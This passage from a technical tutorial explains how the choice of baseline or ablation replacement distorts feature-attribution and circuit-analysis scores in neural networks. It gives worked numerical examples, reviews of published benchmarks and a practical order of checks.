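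Replacing components with zeros can also overstate how well the remaining ones support a prediction on their own. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components behind individual predictions in a language model with the GPT-2 design. Replacing those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with values from other inputs, so the choice made little difference. The choice mattered much more when he kept only those components and replaced all the others. The prediction then stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. Most of what the model's components add at a given position counts against the predicted word, and zeros remove that effect along with everything else.

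The replacement can also create apparent findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small but significant advantage in every model on the type of input they were extracted from. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for this, because zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing.

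A better ablation method can make the choice of replacement matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which accounts for heads already ablated, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested.

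A better replacement also does not repair a circuit that lacks important components. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Optimal ablation improved agreement for some circuits that complete Python documentation, but large gaps remained on the task with Mary and John. Restoring 63 combinations of attention head and word position on that task raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%.

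## How to test whether a baseline is distorting the scores

Scores can look equally plausible whether or not the baseline obscures part of a feature's effect, so checking for distortion requires running the network again. The least demanding checks need only the reference run or a few recalculations, while the most demanding need a model whose true effects the tester already knows.

It makes sense to rule out numerical error first. For Integrated Gradients, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, and adding points to the path if the gap is large relative to the output. The baseline can still distort the scores after the gap closes, because completeness holds for every baseline, including those that hide effects.

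### Inspecting the reference run

Run the network on the baseline and record its output, the weighted sum in each neuron and, in the first layer, every product of a weight and a baseline value. For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), four of the earlier baselines give:

| Baseline | Products | Weighted sum | Sizes of the products added up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
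| (0, 1) | 0 and −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 4 and −4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Checking the output flags only the baseline (1, 0), and checking the weighted sum also flags (0, 1). Only the products flag (2, 4), the baseline that assigned the whole output to x₂. Ignoring signs, its products add up to 8, while those of the real input (2, 1) add up to 5. Any non-zero product is leakage, and a total comparable to the input's is a reason to look further.

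The model's output on the baseline is still worth checking because it can quickly rule a baseline out. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave an image classifier pictures made entirely of baseline values. For most of the baselines they tried, the classifier confidently predicted some class, so it evidently didn't treat those pictures as empty.

In a network with bias terms, the activations of later layers depend on both the bias terms and the baseline. A second run on an input of zeros separates the two effects. If the example neuron has a bias term of −1, its weighted sum is −2 on the baseline (0, 1) and −1 on zeros, so the baseline accounts for the difference of −1.

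This inspection can't show how much the scores have changed, because a leaked value has no effect on them if the ReLU outputs zero throughout. The result also depends on how the data are coded. In standardised data the mean is zero, so every product with a mean baseline is zero too.

### Setting baseline values to zero one at a time

To see the effect on the scores, set one feature's baseline value to zero, leave the others alone and recompute all the scores. Then restore that value and move on to the next feature. Finish with a run in which every baseline value is zero. For the example neuron, the input (2, 1) and the baseline (1, 1), both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give:

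| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the starting point | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

When a feature's own score changes, its baseline value was masking some of its effect. Here the negative effect of x₂ appears in the third row. The run with all zeros, in the last row, is necessary because the two changes together raise the score of x₁ by 2, but separately they raise it by only 1 and 0. This happens because with the baseline (0, 1) the ReLU outputs zero for the first quarter of the path.

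If changing one feature's baseline value changes another feature's score, that is a sign of redistribution. With the baseline (2, 4), the scores of x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 3. Setting only the baseline value of x₁ to zero raises the score of x₁ to about 1.71 and lowers the score of x₂ to about 1.29, although x₂ and its baseline value have stayed the same.

These changes to other features' scores are the more serious warning, because readers can't correct for them as they could in a linear model. A change in a feature's own score may just reflect the comparison the user wanted, as with the applicant whose debt was average.

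The test's main weakness is that it treats zero as the standard. In the earlier example of two networks trained only on adults, moving the baseline age to 0 changed the score much more in one network than in the other, although they agreed about every adult. A large change may therefore reflect how a network happens to behave on inputs unlike its training data. If the field offers a better value for absence, the test can use that instead. If the baseline is already zero, the test changes nothing, and shifting the inputs, as Kindermans and colleagues did, is more informative.

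For a table with 50 columns, the procedure takes 51 more calculations. For an image, changing whole patches is more practical than changing single pixels.

### Giving an important feature its baseline value

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, which make up most of its body, even though the network classifies the photograph correctly. A baseline of any other single colour also hides objects of that colour. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) give the similar example of a dark dog in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. Both examples follow from the missingness property, which Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues prove also holds for LRP with its implied zero and for Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

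One test starts with a feature that should matter. The tester varies it over realistic values to confirm that the output responds, then sets it to its baseline value in the input and computes the scores. If the feature strongly affects the output but scores zero, this suggests that the baseline is distorting the scores. In the example neuron with the baseline (0, 1), x₂ scores zero at the input (2, 1), yet lowering x₂ to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4.

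Since the missingness property guarantees the zero, every fixed baseline fails this test for some input, and failing it once is no reason to reject a baseline. What matters is how often it happens with real data. A tester can count the cases in which an important feature lies at or near its baseline value, and look for them where each type of baseline is most vulnerable:

| Baseline | Inputs to try |
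|---|---|
| One colour | an important object of that colour |
| A blurred copy of the image | a smooth object, or a photograph that is already blurred |
| Random noise | the same image with several different noise samples |
| The mean | a case in which the important feature is average |
| Many training examples | a case in which the important feature has a common value |

A noise baseline can match a pixel by chance and give it a score of zero, so *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests averaging over many samples. Averaging removes the exact zeros, but Hsieh and colleagues note that Expected Gradients still gives lower scores to features whose values are close to those of the baselines. *Visualizing* also tries the image furthest from the input, in which no pixel matches. That baseline avoids the zeros but contains a lot of information about the original image,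 so it hardly represents absence.

A baseline of zeros also fails the test. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. Blood sugar then gets a score of 0, although such a reading would be fatal. This isn't leakage, but it still hides the most important feature from the reader. The test detects both problems but doesn't show which one occurred, which can be determined from the products from the reference run.

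### Using models with known effects

The checks so far compare one set of scores with another. Finding out which set is right requires knowing the correct scores, and one way to do that is to plant an obvious clue in the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner indicates the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients with training images as baselines identified the patch, while an edge detector, which ignores the network, missed it despite drawing a convincing outline of the digit.

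The same data could expose masking. With a black baseline, the patch would score zero for every picture of a 0, even though its blackness is the clue that the digit is a 0.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use tabular data that they generate from a formula:

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + ε

The function g sets the shape of the effects, each β sets the strength of one effect, and ε is random noise. The true effect of feature j in a given case is therefore βⱼg(Xⱼ). Their test of data coding used 12 features of equal strength. The continuous features had means between −2 and 2, and g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained ReLU networks on the data, computed scores for 1,000 new cases and measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects. They repeated all this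 200 times.

With standardised features, most methods agreed well with the true effects, apart from plain gradients and one variant of LRP. With unscaled features, or features divided only by their largest absolute value, the methods with a zero baseline got worse as the effects became more complex. Switching Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to a baseline of feature means fixed this. The mean baseline therefore did better on these features, even though it leaks and a zero baseline is sure not to.

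This is real evidence against zeros in unscaled data, but the measure favours means. Correlation ignores any constant added to or subtracted from all of a feature's scores, and that is exactly what masking does in a linear model. In one of Koenen and Wright's examples, the outcome is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + ε

and X₂ has a mean of 2. If a network has learned this formula, a case with X₂ = 2 gets a score of 2 for that feature with a zero baseline and 0 with a mean baseline. Across many cases, both sets of scores correlate perfectly with the true effect.

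Koenen and Wright's last experiment suggests that correlation misses some differences between methods. They used 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those 10 received the largest scores. Methods with a single mean baseline did noticeably worse than methods that average over many baselines, although the two groups had scored almost the same on correlation. One of their two explanations is that shifted scores disturb the ranking.

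Ren and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts a score as correct only if it lies within 0.01 of the true Shapley value. One of their test functions is

−2.62x₁ − 5x₃ − 1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94) + 1.15(x₅ − 0.91) − 4.23x₇

where x₁ is 0 and the other features are 1. A seventh feature, x₂, has no effect.

| Feature | Correct score | Score with zeros | Score with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
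| x₃ | −5 | −5 | −2.50 |
| x₄ | −0.06 | −0.99 | −0.74 |
| x₅ | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| x₆ | −0.06 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| x₇ | −4.23 | −4.23 | −2.11 |

The mean baseline hides half the effect of x₃ and x₇ because it already supplies a value of about ½ for each. A baseline of zeros recovers both effects in full but gives x₆ the wrong sign. That error comes from the constant 0.94, which acts like a bias term, and not from a leaked baseline value. Across all the functions, 83% of scores were correct with zeros and 73% with means, the opposite of the ranking in Koenen and Wright's unscaled data.

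Both benchmarks assume a starting point for measuring effects. Ren and colleagues measure effects from the feature values at which the formula's terms vanish, which for many of their features is zero. Koenen and Wright's formula could equally be written with X₂ − 2 in place of X₂ and the extra 2 added to β₀, which would change the true effect of an average X₂ from 2 to 0.

A tester can avoid this ambiguity by comparing each score with the exact answer for the chosen baseline, which in a formula like Koenen and Wright's is

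βⱼ × (g(xⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ))

The subtracted part, βⱼg(x′ⱼ), is the amount the baseline masks. Any further discrepancy comes from the method or from what the network failed to learn, which can be substantial. With unscaled data, the networks explained 92% of the variation in the outcome when the effects were linear but only 57% when they were discontinuous.

A good result on generated data may not carry over to a real network. Koenen and Wright used features that were uncorrelated and did not interact, so under the true function, one feature's baseline value cannot affect another feature's score. A test for redistribution needs a formula with interactions, such as the two-feature neuron.

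### Counting interactions

A baseline can also leave or create joint effects of several features, which Ren and colleagues measure with the ratio described earlier. For two features, the joint contribution is

v(both) − v(x₁ only) − v(x₂ only) + v(neither)

where v is the output with only the named features at their real values. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

In Ren and colleagues' earlier example, w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input (3, 4), the baseline (2, 3) gives one contribution, w, from the two features together. The baseline (1, 1) gives four: 2w with both features at their baseline values, −4w from x_p, −3w from x_q and 6w from the two together. These four also add up to the output, w, but they are a complicated description of a simple product. Ren and colleagues prove that m wrong baseline values can turn one contribution into as many as 2ᵐ.

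To get the ratio for a trained network, Ren and colleagues mask a random selection of features and add up the sizes of the contributions. They subtract the amount that an image of pure noise would trigger, since some of that is unavoidable, and divide by the total for the original input. On 20 images from each of two datasets, blurring gave 0.42 for handwritten digits and 0.73 for small colour photographs. Filling the gaps with likely values, based on the visible parts, gave 0.38 and 0.40. For the photographs, this was clearly better than filling them with zeros or means.

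Fewer contributions don't always mean a better baseline, however. The two-feature neuron at the input (2, 1) shows why:

| Contribution | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 4 | 3 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 0 |
| both together | −1 | 0 |

The baseline (0, 1) produces the simpler explanation because it hides the negative effect of x₂. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the input would leave no interactions. Ren and colleagues look for baseline values that work across many inputs, which reduces this risk, but a check on a single input should also include the zeroing test.

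Another problem is that a full count, like exact Shapley values, requires running the model on every combination of features, so it is feasible only for a small table or an image divided into a dozen or so patches.

### Why deletion and insertion scores can't settle the matter

Researchers usually compare attribution methods with two other tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the features in order of score, highest first, and records the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts with all the features removed and restores them in the same order, so a higher total is better.

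Both tests have to put something in place of the removed features, and this fill value is another baseline. For the two-feature neuron, which outputs 3 for the input (2, 1), it decides the result of the deletion test:

| Fill values | Outputs if x₁ goes first | Outputs if x₂ goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, then 0 | 4, then 0 | x₁ first |
| (2, 4) | 3, then 0 | 0, then 0 | x₂ first |

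Attribution ranks x₁ first with a baseline of zeros and x₂ first with the baseline (2, 4). Each ranking does better on the test when removed features are replaced with values from its own baseline. The tests also use only the order of the scores, so they would miss a baseline that halves a feature's score without changing its rank.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that a feature whose value equals the fill value can't affect either test, however important it is. If the explanation and the test share a baseline, the test therefore overlooks the same features as the explanation. Their results for handwritten digits show how much this can matter. These are insertion scores, where higher is better, and Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zeros throughout:

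| Fill value | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 803 | 450 | 393 |
| 0.25 | 424 | 341 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 318 | 382 | 218 |
| 0.75 | 205 | 286 | 221 |
| 1 | 207 | 276 | 235 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first of the three methods by a wide margin when the fill matches its baseline, but last when the fill is white. In a similar test, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that a blurred baseline did especially well when pixels were removed by blurring them.

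Picard and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, using 11 types of fill for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 14,000 explanations from a range of attribution methods. The fills included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled or averaged patches, and images that kept only part of the original's frequency content. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. They found the same in a smaller check with nine fills and 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer.

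Picard and colleagues also show that the problem exists in a linear model. Filling a feature with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order ranks features by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × Input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with zeros all rank them this way. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by ½wᵢ on average, so only the weights matter. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are then optimal. That ranking seems to be backwards, since adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the lowest total comes from starting with the smallest weight. The best ranking still depends on the fill.

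The insertion rankings for ResNet50 were much more stable, but this doesn't necessarily make insertion the better test, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's own activations. Insertion begins with a picture made entirely of fill, so the method that returns the network to familiar images in the fewest steps scores best. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score didn't produce stable rankings either.

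Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Painting over the removed parts with a generative model may instead put the evidence back. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

As a remedy, Picard and colleagues construct a fill image for each network, starting from the average frequency content of the training images and adjusting it to bring the activations entering the last layer as close to zero as possible. If those activations reach zero, only the last layer's bias terms affect the output. This image balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better, although the search may not find the best solution.

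The image may be a better fill for deletion tests, but as an attribution baseline it can still mask effects, just as an output-neutral baseline can. Its pixel values can enter the first layer and cancel later.

Hsieh and colleagues propose a test that needs no fill. They look for the smallest change to the highest-scoring features that alters the predicted class, and then for the smallest such change to all the other features. If the right features have the highest scores, the first change should be small and the second large. This test can reveal important black pixels, such as those in the empty area of a 7 that would turn it into a 9 if they were white. However, it measures how easily features could change the decision, not how much they contributed to the output. Finding the smallest change exactly is also impractical for large networks, so Hsieh and colleagues use an approximate search.

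### An order of work

Most of these checks are unnecessary for most explanations. A practitioner could begin with the cheap ones and stop once the remaining doubt no longer affects the conclusion:

1. Write down the question and the baseline that matches it, in the original units and as the numbers that enter the network.
2. Confirm that the scores add up as they should.
3. Inspect the reference run. If every product in the first layer is zero, no baseline value has leaked, and the remaining concerns are the bias terms and whether zero is a sensible comparison.
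4. If there are non-zero products, set the baseline values to zero one at a time, starting with the features that matter to the conclusion. Include features with suspiciously low scores, since a masked feature won't appear at the top of the list.
5. Look for important features that are at or near their baseline values, and vary them to see whether the output responds.
6. If the method will support many decisions, test it on generated data that resembles the real data, with some interactions. Count interactions if the number of features allows it.

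If the scores change a lot in step 4, the practitioner has to decide whether the original comparison was the intended one. If it was, the practitioner can keep the scores as long as the report states the baseline. If the aim was to measure each feature's whole effect, the practitioner needs to change the baseline.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study reporting attribution scores. Several items concern the baseline directly. Researchers should state the baseline, or the set of reference examples and its size, along with what counts as an absent feature and the path, number of steps and random seeds. They should also name the exact output they explained, report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and list the known weaknesses that apply. Sarpong and Commey also consider it a fault to present baseline-dependent scores as the only correct ones.

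Two researchers proposed the checklist. It is not an agreed standard, and it does not fully cover reference leakage. Under the checklist, "zero" is enough to describe a baseline, but a reader also needs to know what zero means in the coding and whether the reference run included the bias terms. One of the worked examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 without saying what filled the missing pixels, although the same paper warns that insertion scores depend strongly on the baseline.

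For the two-feature neuron, a short but useful statement could read: "We used Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 1), in the network's own units. The network has no bias terms, and its output on the baseline is 0. Setting the second baseline value to zero changes the scores from 3 and 0 to 4 and −1."
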